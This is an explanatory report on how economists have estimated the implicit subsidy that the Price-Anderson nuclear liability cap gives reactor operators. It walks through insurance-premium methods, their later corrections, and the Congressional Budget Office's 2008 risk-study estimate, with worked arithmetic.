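# Estimates of the Implicit Subsidy from Nuclear Accident Liability Caps

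## What a liability cap transfers, and how the American cap works

A nuclear liability cap is a legal limit on what a reactor's operator, and anyone else responsible for an accident there, must pay for offsite damage, meaning harm to people and property outside the plant. Many countries with nuclear power have one. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets the limit, which is now about $16 billion per accident. If an accident does more damage than that, the operator owes nothing further. The rest falls on the victims, or on taxpayers if Congress votes to compensate them.

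The implicit subsidy, as economists call it, is the yearly value to operators of not having to bear or insure losses above the cap. Published estimates run from well under a hundredth of a cent to several cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity. The word "subsidy" is disputed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), critics of the American law use it, while supporters reply that the law gives victims an assured source of payment. The same arithmetic can be used to value proposed caps on what developers of artificial intelligence would owe after a disaster.

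### The value of a cap in a year without an accident

No American nuclear accident has cost anywhere near the cap. The costliest, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, led to about $71 million in payments, all covered by private insurance. The cap is still valuable to reactor owners, just as fire insurance is valuable in years when the house does not burn. Without the cap, an owner would bear a cost every year, whether by buying more insurance, holding capital in reserve or leaving its shareholders exposed to ruin.

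To put a number on this, let L be the offsite damage that one reactor causes in a given year (zero in nearly every year) and let C be the cap. The operator escapes L − C when the damage exceeds the cap and escapes nothing otherwise, which in symbols is max(L − C, 0). The implicit subsidy in its barest form is the expected value of that amount, the average over everything that could happen in the year, weighted by probability:

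S = E[max(L − C, 0)]

Because two severe accidents at one reactor in one year are so improbable, S is approximately the accident frequency times the average loss above the cap. The average includes all accidents, with those below the cap counted as zero. The loss above the cap has the same form as the payoff of a call option on the total loss, with the cap as the strike price.

Suppose a reactor can have only one kind of accident, which does $100 billion of offsite damage and happens once in 100,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The expected loss is $1 million per reactor-year. A $16 billion cap leaves $84 billion of the damage uncovered, so the industry bears $160,000 of the expected loss and other people bear $840,000, which is the subsidy. The United States has 94 licensed reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy*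 (2026). At the assumed frequency, a fleet of that size would have one such accident in roughly 1,060 years and receive a combined subsidy of $79 million a year.

The subsidy is proportional to the frequency of accidents, so an accident ten times as likely raises it to $8.4 million. Above the cap, the subsidy grows more than proportionally with the size of the loss. With the same $16 billion cap, a $20 billion accident leaves $4 billion uncovered and a $40 billion accident leaves $24 billion, so doubling the damage multiplies the uncovered loss by six. Much of the subsidy can therefore come from the tail of the distribution, the rare and very large losses for which there is the least evidence.

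It also follows that an analyst cannot put the cost of the average accident into the formula. The American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54*, which defends the act, cites modelled offsite costs of $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion for accidents at American plants. These estimates come from probabilistic risk assessments, engineering studies that combine the probabilities of component failures and human errors. If the two ends of that range were equally likely, the average accident would cost $31.4 billion, which is $15.1 billion above a cap of $16.3 billion. But the smaller accident would cost less than the cap and the larger would exceed it by $40.5 billion, so the correct average excess is $20.3 billion, about a third higher.

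### From dollars per reactor-year to cents per kWh

Risk studies give costs in dollars per reactor-year, while energy policy debates usually use costs per kWh. Converting between them requires only the reactor's yearly output. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running at full power for 91 percent of the year's 8,760 hours generates about 8 billion kWh. Dividing $840,000 by 8 billion kWh gives $0.000105 per kWh, or about 0.01 cents.

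At that output, each $1 million per reactor-year equals 0.0125 cents per kWh. One cent per kWh equals $80 million per reactor-year, or about $7.5 billion a year for 94 reactors of this size. A reactor half as large with the same subsidy in dollars has twice the subsidy per kWh.

### What a risk load adds

The $840,000 is a fair premium, equal to the expected yearly loss with nothing added for expenses, profit or uncertainty. A commercial insurer would add a risk load, a charge for bearing losses that are very large or poorly known, because it must have the money available whenever an accident happens.

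How much more than the fair premium an insurer would charge depends heavily on how it arranges its capital. Suppose investors put up $84 billion as collateral and want 0.1 percent a year on top of the expected loss (an assumption for illustration, not a market price). If the collateral backs a single reactor, this extra charge is $84 million a year, a hundred times the fair premium and about one cent per kWh. If the same $84 billion backs all 94 reactors, which is reasonable if two such accidents in one year are very unlikely, the extra charge falls to about $0.9 million per reactor, and the total is roughly double the fair premium.

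Uncertainty about the accident frequency can also raise the premium, even before the insurer adds a risk load for the chance of having misjudged the odds. An insurer that thinks the true frequency is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in 10,000 should use the mean, 5.5 in 100,000. The fair premium is then $4.6 million, more than five times the figure at the lower frequency.

The load belongs in the subsidy if the aim is to measure the operator's gain, because without the cap the operator would have to pay the market price for cover or carry the risk itself. If the aim is to measure the average cost that the cap leaves to the public, the fair premium is the right figure. However, the public also carries risk without being paid for it, and whether to charge for that is a matter of judgment.

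### The American cap from 1957 to 2065

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to make money available to the public after an accident and to remove the fear of enormous claims that kept private firms out of the new industry, as Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. The original arrangement relied openly on the taxpayer, combining $60 million of private insurance per plant with a federal guarantee of up to $500 million per accident, according to Bradley (2024) in *A Permanent Subsidy?*, a critical history from a free-market energy blog. Congress meant the law to last ten years. In 1966 it extended the act for another ten, and the private share rose to $74 million.

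The 1975 amendments began to shift the second part of the cover from the government to the reactor owners, who would contribute after an accident at any plant. The 1988 amendments steeply raised the owners' contributions and increased the cap from hundreds of millions of dollars to billions ($9.43 billion, according to Bradley). The 1988 amendments also let federal district courts hear all claims from a nuclear accident, with most of the substantive rules taken from the law of the state where it happened.

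A further extension in 2005 carried the act to the end of 2025. In March 2024 Congress added 40 years, extending it to December 31, 2065 (Morgan Lewis, *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework*, 2024). These dates matter only for new reactors, because a reactor that already has the protection keeps it for as long as it operates, even if the act lapses.

### The layers of cover today

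The primary layer is $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site, even if the site has two or three reactors. The law sets this amount at the most that private insurers will offer, and it rose from $450 million to $500 million in January 2024. A single pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all of these policies. In 2025 the average premium was about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor and about $1.5 million across all sites, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The single-reactor premium is 0.22 percent of the amount insured, or about 0.014 cents per kWh at 8 billion kWh a year. It is slightly higher than the fair premium for the $84 billion excess in the example above, because smaller claims are much more likely than catastrophic ones and because a real premium includes expenses and a risk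 load.

Above $500 million comes the second layer. Every owner in the pool owes a retrospective premium, a payment due only after an accident, of up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. It makes no difference whose reactor failed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted 95 reactors in the pool in July 2025: 94 operating ones and San Onofre Unit 1, which no longer runs but still takes part. If a court finds that the claims may exceed both layers, owners can also face a surcharge of up to 5 percent, about $7.9 million per reactor. The total is then:

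- without the surcharge, 95 × $158.0 million = $15.0 billion, plus $0.5 billion of primary insurance, or $15.5 billion;
- with the surcharge, 95 × $165.9 million = $15.8 billion, plus $0.5 billion, or $16.3 billion.

No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so the pool yields at most about $2.3 billion annually and collecting the full sum would take nearly seven years. This delay lowers the present value of what owners would pay. No owner has yet had to pay, because all claims to date have stayed within the primary layer.

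The limit applies to each incident, so it can be much higher when an accident involves several reactors at one site. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved releases from three reactors. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar event in the United States would have a limit of $47.8 billion, because owners would owe three sets of retrospective premiums. Media reports put the damage to the public from Fukushima at more than $90 billion, so the tripled limit would cover only about half of such a loss.

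Reactors below 100 megawatts of electric capacity pay no retrospective premiums and carry between $4.5 million and $74 million of private insurance (very small research reactors carry less). For these reactors the federal government is still the second insurer, as in the 1957 design, and pays for damage above the private insurance until the total reaches $560 million.

The amounts for large reactors appear unchanged in 2026. The reactor owner Constellation dates the last adjustment to January 1, 2024, in the note *Commitments and Contingencies* to its accounts, and the law requires an inflation adjustment at least every five years. The size of the pool is less certain, because Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) counts 95 operating reactors, one more than before. The addition is probably Palisades in Michigan, which returned to the NRC's oversight of operating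 reactors in August 2025, as its manager HDI reported to the agency. If Palisades also pays into the pool, the total rises by $158 million, or about 1 percent.

Other changes in 2026 did not alter the cap. In May the Supreme Court declined to review an appeals court ruling that lets plaintiffs rely on state standards of care, even against a company that followed federal safety rules. Courts in other parts of the country treat compliance as a defense, so a company's exposure now depends on location, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026). In the formula, a looser standard raises L and leaves C unchanged, which makes the cap slightly more valuable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed rule on very small reactors, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors with Comparable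 Risk Profiles* (2026), would amend the agency's liability regulations, among others. The nuclear bills that the House passed in November deal with fuel, licensing, staffing and disclosure (Keith, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*, 2026).

### Who pays for whom

Once claims reach the limit, the industry's duty to pay ends. Congress has promised to consider further relief, but it must approve any payment, and the act names no source for the money. Victims cannot claim on their own policies either, because all American property and liability insurance excludes nuclear accidents.

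For the $100 billion accident, with 95 reactors in the pool and the surcharge in force, the bill divides as follows.

| Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurers of the site | $0.5 billion |
| Owner of the damaged reactor | $0.17 billion |
| Owners of the other 94 reactors | $15.6 billion |
| Victims, or taxpayers if Congress agrees | $83.7 billion |

The last two rows show different transfers. The $83.7 billion goes from the public to the industry, and the formula measures this transfer when C is the full limit. The $15.6 billion goes from owners whose reactors ran safely to the owner whose reactor had the accident. A $10 billion accident would involve only the second kind of transfer. Owners would owe $100 million for each reactor in the pool, and the public would owe nothing.

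The expected transfers between owners can cancel out. If every reactor has the same one-in-100,000 annual risk, each owner receives protection from the others worth about $156,000 per reactor-year (a hundred-thousandth of $15.6 billion) and owes them protection with the same expected cost. The arrangement is then ordinary mutual insurance, and the only net transfer is from the public.

The result changes if one reactor is ten times as likely as the rest to have the accident. Its owner receives protection worth $1.56 million a year and gives only $156,000 worth in return, a net gain of $1.4 million at the expense of the safer plants. The retrospective premium is the same for every large reactor regardless of its safety record, which is one reason Bradley objects to the act. An owner still has reasons to avoid an accident, since it would lose the plant and must carry at least $1.06 billion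 of separate insurance for stabilizing and cleaning up the site. But the owner of the damaged reactor pays less than a fifth of 1 percent of the offsite bill in the table.

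## The 1990 estimate from insurance premiums and its 1998 correction

The premium for the primary layer is the only market price in the American system that reflects the risk of offsite damage. Insurers set it with their own money at stake, so it may indicate how large they think the risk is. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (1990), Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell took the price of the first $160 million of cover and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate for a worst-case accident, and fitted a curve through the two to estimate the expected loss above the cap. They put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor-year before 1982, when the cap was $560 million, and at $22 million after the 1988 amendments, which raised the cap to about $7 billion. For a reactor generating 8 billion kWh a year, these figures equal 0.75 and 0.28 cents per kWh.

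Later work lowered both figures. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a short comment with the same title, found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. Horst (2006), in *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, then found a mathematical error in both papers, and correcting it reduces the remaining estimate by more than 99 percent.

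### The two inputs

Horst reports that in 1984 reactor operators paid an average of $0.4 million a year for the $160 million of private cover, and that under the contracts owners could get back 70 percent of a premium after ten years without losses. In their calculation, Dubin and Rothwell treated 70 percent of the premium, or $0.28 million, as the insurers' expected loss and the rest as overhead and profit.

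The second input came from a 1985 assessment by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It put the offsite property damage from a worst-case accident at $10 billion and the yearly chance of one at 0.00008 percent per reactor, or once in 1.25 million reactor-years. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of only $8,000 per reactor-year. If the subsidy is in the millions, nearly all of it must come from smaller, much more likely accidents.

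Dubin and Rothwell had already noticed that the two inputs did not fit together well. Their *Preparing for the Improbable* (1987) reported an average premium of about $800,000, twice Horst's figure for 1984. They assumed that administration took 60 percent of this and that a serious accident would cost the insurers about $35 million on average. The premium then implied that each reactor had about a 0.9 percent chance of a serious accident each year, thirty times the commission's estimate of 0.03 percent for a core meltdown. Dubin and Rothwell concluded that private insurance was extremely expensive to administer, or that insurers thought reactors much more dangerous than the regulator did, or both. The 1990 method takes one number from the insurers and one from the commission and treats them as two points on the same curve.

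### The curve between the two points

Dubin and Rothwell assumed that losses follow a log-logistic distribution. With L as the offsite loss in millions of dollars, the chance that a reactor causes a loss greater than L in a year is

P(loss > L) = 1 / (1 + e^a × L^b)

The parameter a sets the general level of risk, and b sets how quickly the chance falls as losses grow. For large losses the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so each doubling of the loss divides the chance by about 2^b. If b is 1.24, the value in Horst's corrected fit, a $1 billion accident is about 2.4 times as likely as a $2 billion accident.

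In *Capping Environmental Liability*, a later article summarizing their work on the United States and Canada, Heyes and Liston-Heyes trace the choice of distribution to engineering studies that model a serious accident as a sequence of independent failures. In those models the logarithm of the loss follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly fatter tails than the normal distribution. They say they adopted this result as expert judgment and did not derive it themselves.

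Two unknowns need two equations. In the first, Dubin and Rothwell set the insurers' expected payout equal to $0.28 million, where f(L) is the probability density of the loss:

∫ from 1 to 160 of L × f(L) dL = 0.28

The lower limit is 1 because the method ignores losses under $1 million. In the second, the curve must agree with the regulator about the worst case:

P(loss > 10,000) = 0.0000008

Once a and b are known, the subsidy is the expected loss above the cap C, the same quantity as in the formula E[max(L − C, 0)], except that both papers stopped counting at $10 billion:

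S = ∫ from C to 10,000 of (L − C) × f(L) dL

This calculation uses no data on losses between $160 million and $10 billion. With the cap at $560 million, all of the estimated subsidy comes from losses in that range, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

### What the insurers had agreed to pay

The first equation has an error in it. It counts a $100 million accident as a $100 million claim on the insurers, which is right, but it counts a $1 billion accident as no claim at all. Dubin and Rothwell had read the contract as covering accidents with total damage between $1 million and $160 million. As Heyes and Liston-Heyes explain in their later article, the insurers in fact owe the first $160 million of any accident, however large. The correct equation has a second term for accidents that use up the whole policy:

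∫ from 1 to 160 of L × f(L) dL + 160 × P(loss > 160) = 0.28

The same $0.28 million now has to cover both the small accidents and the first $160 million of every large one. Large accidents must therefore be less likely than Dubin and Rothwell's curve implied, which lowers the expected loss above the cap.

A rough bound shows that Dubin and Rothwell's published figures were too high to fit the insurance contract. The insurers pay $160 million on each accident that causes more than $160 million of damage. If their total expected payout is $0.28 million a year, the annual chance of such an accident is at most 0.28/160, or 0.175 percent. Even if every such accident caused the full $10 billion of damage, the expected loss above a $560 million cap would be 0.00175 × $9,440 million, or $16.5 million a year, and the expected loss above a $7 billion cap would be $5.3 million. The published figures,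 $60 million and $22 million, are far higher.

Heyes and Liston-Heyes repeated the calculation with the corrected equation and estimated a subsidy of about $13.3 million per reactor-year before the 1988 amendments and $2.3 million after them. These figures are lower than the original estimates by factors of 4.5 and almost 10, respectively. Both are inside the bound. Heyes and Liston-Heyes considered the subsidy significant but not particularly large next to a power station's balance sheet.

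### The missing term

The $2.3 million estimate is also inconsistent with the accident probability it is supposed to use. With a cap of $7 billion and a worst case of $10 billion, no accident in the model can leave more than $3 billion uncovered. An expected uncovered loss of $2.3 million a year per reactor therefore requires an accident above $7 billion at least once in about 1,300 reactor-years, or about once every 13 years for a fleet of 100 reactors. No smooth curve of this family can fit both that frequency and the regulator's estimate that a $10 billion accident happens once in 1.25 million reactor-years.

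Horst found a likely reason in how both papers calculated the probability density of the loss, L. The bell-shaped logistic curve gives the density of a + b × ln(L), which is on a logarithmic scale. Converting this to a density in dollars requires multiplying by b/L, because a fixed step on the logarithmic scale covers a wider range of dollars as L grows. Both papers left this factor out. For given values of a and b, omitting it hardly changes the density at $1 million but makes it several thousand times too high at $7 billion.

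The fitting rule may also have contributed. Heyes and Liston-Heyes describe a rule, taken from Dubin and Rothwell, that multiplies two ratios, each comparing the two sides of one of the two equations. They chose a and b to bring the product close to one. They state that this brings both ratios close to one, but a curve that made the worst case a thousand times too likely and explained only a thousandth of the premium would also have a product of one.

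With the factor restored and both equations satisfied, Horst obtains a = 2.61 and b = 1.24. This curve gives the following chances.

| Offsite loss greater than | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 15 |
| $160 million | 1 in 7,400 |
| $560 million | 1 in 35,000 |
| $7.15 billion | 1 in 825,000 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 1.25 million |

The subsidy is then $33,000 per reactor-year under the old cap and about $3,000 under the new one. The second figure is small partly because Horst puts the new cap at $7.15 billion, not far below the largest loss the model allows.

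Horst's correction also makes the 1998 correction almost irrelevant. Refitting the corrected curve with Dubin and Rothwell's mistaken reading of the contract gives a subsidy under the old cap of about $33,800, compared with $33,300 under the right reading. The misreading makes a large difference only when the curve is not required to fit the regulator's estimate of the worst case.

Horst himself points out a weakness in the new curve. A one-in-15 annual chance of an accident above $1 million at each reactor would mean about seven such accidents a year in a fleet of 100, far more than the industry has had. The premium leads to this result because, if large accidents are as rare as the regulator thinks, only a great many small ones can account for what insurers charge.

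He therefore tried other versions. In one, he treated the refund as a payment due ten years later and set overheads and profit at 42 percent. These changes cut the share of the premium left for expected claims by more than half, but lowered the subsidy under the old cap only from $33,000 to $28,000. In another, he fixed the chance of any accident above $1 million at 0.057 percent a year, close to the figure that the insurance scholar Denenberg had derived from premiums in the 1970s. This raised the subsidy under the old cap to $239,000 and left the subsidy under the new cap at about $3,000.

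The worst-case figure mattered much more. The commission's $10 billion covered only property, not deaths or injuries. An Atomic Energy Commission study from the early 1960s, which Denenberg cites, estimated the total at $40.5 billion, including $23.5 billion for deaths and injuries. Horst raised the worst case to $500 billion, a figure he calls arbitrary, without changing its probability. The table shows how the estimates changed, in millions of dollars per reactor-year.

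| Estimate | Cap of $560 million | Cap after 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | 60 | 22 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, contract corrected | 13.3 | 2.3 |
| Horst, contract and density corrected | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| Horst, with adjusted premium and $500 billion worst case | 1.16 | 0.96 |
| Horst, with adjusted premium, fixed accident rate and $500 billion worst case | 5.1 | 3.2 |

The last figure in the table is higher than Heyes and Liston-Heyes's $2.3 million, but it does not confirm their estimate because it assumes a worst case fifty times as large. It does show that a subsidy of $2.3 million is possible if losses could be that large, even though the calculation that first produced the $2.3 million estimate was wrong.

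### Whether insurers know the risk

In a 2002 article in Regulation, the Cato Institute's policy magazine, Anthony Heyes called the two sets of published estimates unreliable at best and deeply flawed at worst, and noted that he was an author of one of them. As far as he knew, they were the only formal attempts to measure the American subsidy, and the second was a three-page correction of the first.

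Heyes's main objection was that insurers don't know the true accident probabilities, so economists can't infer them from premiums. Economists often infer hidden information from people's choices, and Dubin and Rothwell applied the same logic to insurers, as if insurers knew the probabilities and had priced their policies accordingly. But insurers have hardly any large nuclear claims to learn from, so Heyes described the situation as "symmetric ignorance", in which the insurer knows no more than the economist. He thought the true subsidy could well be ten times his own estimate, and he did not claim that his number was closer to the truth than Dubin and Rothwell's. His own guess was anywhere between 0.5 and 30 cents per kWh. Heyes also quotes Rothwell as saying that it was time to re-examine the approach and that its results "depend crucially on assumptions."

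In partial answer to this objection, the premium can be informative even if insurers do not know the true risk, because it reflects what people with money at stake were willing to accept after careful guesswork. But there is only one insurance pool, so no competitor's price can correct a bad guess. And even if insurers knew the risk exactly, the first-layer premium would be a poor guide to the risk of the largest accidents. Insurers pay the same $160 million for a $200 million accident as for a $200 billion one, so their price depends only on how often accidents reach each dollar of the layer they cover.

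Denenberg reasoned that $1,000 of premium bought $1 million of cover and that $580 of it was for expected claims, which implies one claim in about 1,700 reactor-years. Multiplied by $40 billion per accident, this gives $23.5 million per reactor-year, close to Dubin and Rothwell's later estimate of $22 million. But the calculation applies the cost of the worst accident to every accident. Dubin and Rothwell rejected it for that reason and tried to improve on it with their curve. The two figures seem to agree by coincidence.

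### The same calculation with a 2025 premium

A simple version of the method with current numbers shows how little the premium decides. Set the expected loss in the first $500 million at $1 million a year, slightly less than the $1.1 million that the owner of a one-reactor site paid on average in 2025. Ignore accidents below $1 million, as the earlier papers did. Let the chance of exceeding a loss fall as a power of its size:

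P(loss > L) = k / L^b

The log-logistic curve has this form for large losses. The premium gives one equation for k and b, and an assumed yearly chance of an accident that does more than $100 billion of damage gives the other. The subsidy is the expected loss between a $16 billion cap and an upper limit of $500 billion.

| Assumed chance of a loss above $100 billion | Expected loss in first $500 million | Fitted b | Expected loss between $16 billion and $500 billion |
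|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 million | 1.04 | $0.35 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | 0.76 | $3.4 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $2 million | 1.11 | $0.35 million |

The first two rows use the same premium, but their subsidies differ by a factor of ten because the assumed chances do. In the third row, the expected loss in the insured layer is twice as large, yet the subsidy rises by only about $5,000, from $346,000 to $351,000. To estimate the subsidy, an analyst has to get the chance of a $100 billion accident from another source, and then hardly needs the premium.

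Changing the premium has little effect on the subsidy because the curve must still pass through the assumed point at $100 billion, which lies inside the range that the subsidy covers. A higher premium tilts the curve around that point, making losses below $100 billion more likely and losses above it less likely, and the two effects nearly cancel. The premium also has a small effect in Horst's version. Doubling his premium to the $800,000 in Dubin and Rothwell's working paper, while keeping the 30 percent deduction and the same worst case, increases the subsidy under the old cap by about a sixth, to $39,000.

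Like Horst's fit, these curves also make accidents implausibly frequent. In the first row, each reactor has a 15 percent chance every year of an accident that does more than $1 million of offsite damage. A more realistic model would treat small accidents and catastrophes separately, as Horst did when he fixed the accident rate. That would describe small accidents better, but the chance of a catastrophe would still be just as much an assumption.

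Without an assumption about the tail, the premium only sets an upper limit. Insurers who expect to pay $1 million a year on a $500 million policy must believe that accidents above $500 million happen at most once in 500 reactor-years. If every such accident did $500 billion of damage, the expected loss above $16 billion would be $968 million per reactor-year, or about 12 cents per kWh. The lower limit is zero, and every published estimate that starts from premiums falls well within this range.

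### The government's 1992 figure

The estimate became influential through a 1992 study of federal energy subsidies by the Energy Information Administration, the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy. The study valued the liability cap at $3.05 billion a year for the whole industry, in 1991 dollars. An article in Grist, an environmental news site, gives the same estimate as roughly $30 million per reactor. People who cite the estimate often present it as the government's own finding.

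The agency's estimate appears to be Dubin and Rothwell's $22 million per reactor, adjusted for inflation. The Safe Energy Communication Council, a coalition of environmental and consumer groups, says in its fact sheet *Is the Price-Anderson Act a Subsidy?* that the agency relied on their results, and cites the page of the 1992 report where it did so. The arithmetic supports this. Consumer prices rose by about 27 percent between 1985 and 1991. If the $22 million is in 1985 dollars, as Horst treats it, it becomes about $28 million, and multiplying by the roughly 110 reactors then in operation gives nearly $3.1 billion.

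The 1992 figure is therefore not an independent check on the 1990 paper, and it contains the same misreading of the insurance contracts. The 1998 correction would reduce the 1992 figure to about $320 million a year. Horst's correction would reduce it to less than half a million dollars for the entire fleet, but only if one also accepts that no accident can cause more than $10 billion in damage.

The Grist article's author told the Senate that estimates of the subsidy ranged from $237 million to $3.5 billion a year. The lower figure is Heyes and Liston-Heyes's $2.3 million multiplied by the 103 reactors that Heyes counted in 2002. The upper figure is close to 103 times $33 million, Heyes's value for Dubin and Rothwell's estimate in 2001 dollars. Both figures therefore apparently come from one method, before and after a single correction, with inflation added only to the upper one. The author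 also argued that the total since 1957 probably exceeded $100 billion. That total applies the yearly figure for a full fleet to decades when far fewer reactors were running.

In 1975 the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, produced a much lower estimate, also based on premiums. It estimated what the additional insurance would cost without the cap, assuming that owners would get two-thirds of their premiums back after ten years without accidents. The fact sheet converts the result to between $317,000 and $403,000 per reactor-year in 2001 dollars, depending on how many reactors shared a site, and Dubin and Rothwell's estimate to $32 million, about 80 to 100 times as much.

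## The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate from reactor risk studies

Economists cannot work out the chance of a catastrophe from insurance premiums, so the Congressional Budget Office, which analyzes spending and policy for Congress, used engineering studies of reactor accidents. Its estimate appears in a one-page box in *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, a chapter of its 2008 report on nuclear power. The office valued the American cap at about $600,000 per reactor-year, or 0.0075 cents per kWh, roughly a quarter of Heyes and Liston-Heyes's $2.3 million. It concluded that making operators pay for full insurance would probably raise the cost of electricity from a new reactor by no more than 1 percent.

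However, the accident size and frequency printed in the box do not give $600,000. They give $15,000.

### From a failed generator to a number of deaths

A probabilistic risk assessment starts with a list of things that can go wrong at a plant, such as a broken pipe or the loss of power from the grid. For each one, analysts draw a tree that branches according to whether each safety system works. They estimate each system's chance of failure from the failure rates of its pumps, valves and generators and the chance of human error. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the frequency of that sequence of events. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all branches that end with badly overheated fuel.

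Suppose a plant loses its connection to the grid once every 20 years. All the backup generators fail in one of every 1,000 such outages, and in one of five of those cases the operators cannot restore power before the fuel overheats. This sequence therefore damages the core 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.2 times per reactor-year, or once in 100,000 reactor-years. The containment, the sealed building around the reactor, must also fail before much radioactive material can escape. If it fails in one case out of 100, a large release occurs once in 10 million reactor-years. If the release would cause 1,000 deaths, the expected toll is 0.0001 deaths per reactor-year, or $500 a year at $5 million per death. These numbers are invented, but a real assessment has the same structure, with thousands of branches.

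The office took its accident frequencies from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks*, a 1990 study of five American plants. The study estimated how often the core would be damaged, whether the containment would hold, how much radioactive material would escape and how it would affect people nearby. It then multiplied the frequency of each accident by its consequences and added the products.

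Many of the inputs had never been observed, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission relied on expert judgment. In a worked example for Surry, a plant in southeastern Virginia, experts estimated the pressure at which the containment would fail and the share of each of nine groups of radioactive substances that would leave the damaged core. Seven panels of three to ten experts supplied such judgments for the 1990 study. They first practiced on questions with known answers, because people tend to be too confident when they estimate probabilities, and then had one to four months to prepare. The commission's staff interviewed nearly all of them individually and gave each expert equal weight.

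A computer drew many samples from the resulting distributions and ran each through the whole chain of calculations. This produced a range of possible risks for each plant, which the commission said must be considered subjective. The detailed Surry volume, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Evaluation of severe accident risks*, gives more weight to this range than to any single best figure.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also advised caution with core damage frequencies below one in 100,000 reactor-years, because an assessment cannot include every event (Nuclear Regulatory Commission). For estimated risks to the public, it advised caution below one in 10 million. If a model estimates that a disaster happens once in 30 million years but omits a cause that would produce one every million years, the estimated frequency is about 30 times too low.

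### How the office reached $600,000

*Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (Falk 2008) mainly compared the levelized cost of new reactors with that of coal and gas plants. Levelized cost is the average price per unit of electricity at which a plant recovers all its costs over its life. Falk, who worked at the Congressional Budget Office, found that new reactors would cost about 30 percent more than conventional coal or gas plants without a price on carbon or the tax credits and loan guarantees in a 2005 energy law. His cost assumptions, and so this gap, already reflected the liability cap. In a side calculation, he estimated how much removing the cap would add to the cost of nuclear power.

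In 2008 the liability cap was about $10 billion, including $300 million in the primary layer. The Congressional Budget Office defined the subsidy as the difference between the premium for full coverage and the premium for $10 billion of coverage. To estimate it, the office needed to know how often accidents would cause damage above the cap and how much damage they would do.

The Congressional Budget Office took the frequencies from the results for Surry because utilities planned several new reactors in parts of the Southeast with population densities roughly similar to Surry's. The office read the 1990 study as showing that an accident that began inside the plant, through faulty equipment or human error, would cause more than 10 deaths at most once in a million years, and that a fire would cause more than 1,000 deaths at most once in a million years.

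The office estimated injuries and property damage from a 1982 study that modeled a release at Limerick, a plant near Philadelphia. It calls the study a Department of Energy report, but according to the foreword, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission hired Sandia National Laboratories to do the analysis as groundwork for new rules on where reactors could be built. The office inferred the cost of an accident at Surry from the deaths, injuries and property damage modeled for Limerick. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million.

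The office did not publish the casualty numbers or the property damage, so readers cannot reproduce this step from the report alone. The result depends heavily on the ratio of injuries to deaths. With no injuries and no property damage, a $500 billion accident would mean 100,000 deaths. With three injuries for each death and still no property damage, liability would be $12.5 million per death, including the injuries, and 40,000 deaths would bring the total to $500 billion.

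The office concluded that an accident causing about $500 billion in damage would happen on average three times in 100 million years, and it put the expected cost at about $600,000 a year. It left out accidents that killed nobody, because the $10 billion might already cover them, and so counted the whole $600,000 as the subsidy. It also calculated that if the Surry data understated the cost of fatal accidents by a factor of ten, the premium would rise by $6 million a year and the levelized cost by 1 percent.

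### The published arithmetic

Three accidents in 100 million years is a frequency of 0.00000003 a year. Multiplying that by $500 billion gives $15,000 a year. Excluding the $10 billion that the industry would pay lowers this only to $14,700. The result would reach $600,000 only if a $500 billion accident happened 1.2 times in a million years, 40 times the frequency given in the box.

The conversion to a share of levelized cost is sound. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Methodology Behind the Levelized Cost Analysis*, a supplement to the report, puts the cost of nuclear electricity at $72.31 per megawatt-hour and assumes that a reactor runs at 90 percent of capacity. A 1,000-megawatt reactor would produce about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, so $6 million a year adds 76 cents, or 1 percent, to the cost of each megawatt-hour.

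| Basis | Expected damage per reactor-year | Cents per kWh | Share of levelized cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident size and frequency as printed | $15,000 | 0.0002 | 0.003% |
| The office's stated result | $600,000 | 0.0075 | 0.1% |
| The office's tenfold test | $6 million | 0.075 | 1% |

Neither the report nor its supplement reconciles the first two rows. The printed report has the same figures as the web version, so the mismatch did not arise when the chapter was put online. The supplement includes a term for liability insurance in a plant's operating costs but gives no accident frequencies or damages.

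Smaller fatal accidents are also unlikely to account for the missing $585,000. The two Surry frequencies add up to at most two accidents in a million years. Those accidents would have to cost more than $290 billion on average to account for the difference, although one of the two groups includes accidents with as few as 10 deaths. More frequent accidents with a handful of deaths would mostly cost less than the cap and add nothing to the subsidy.

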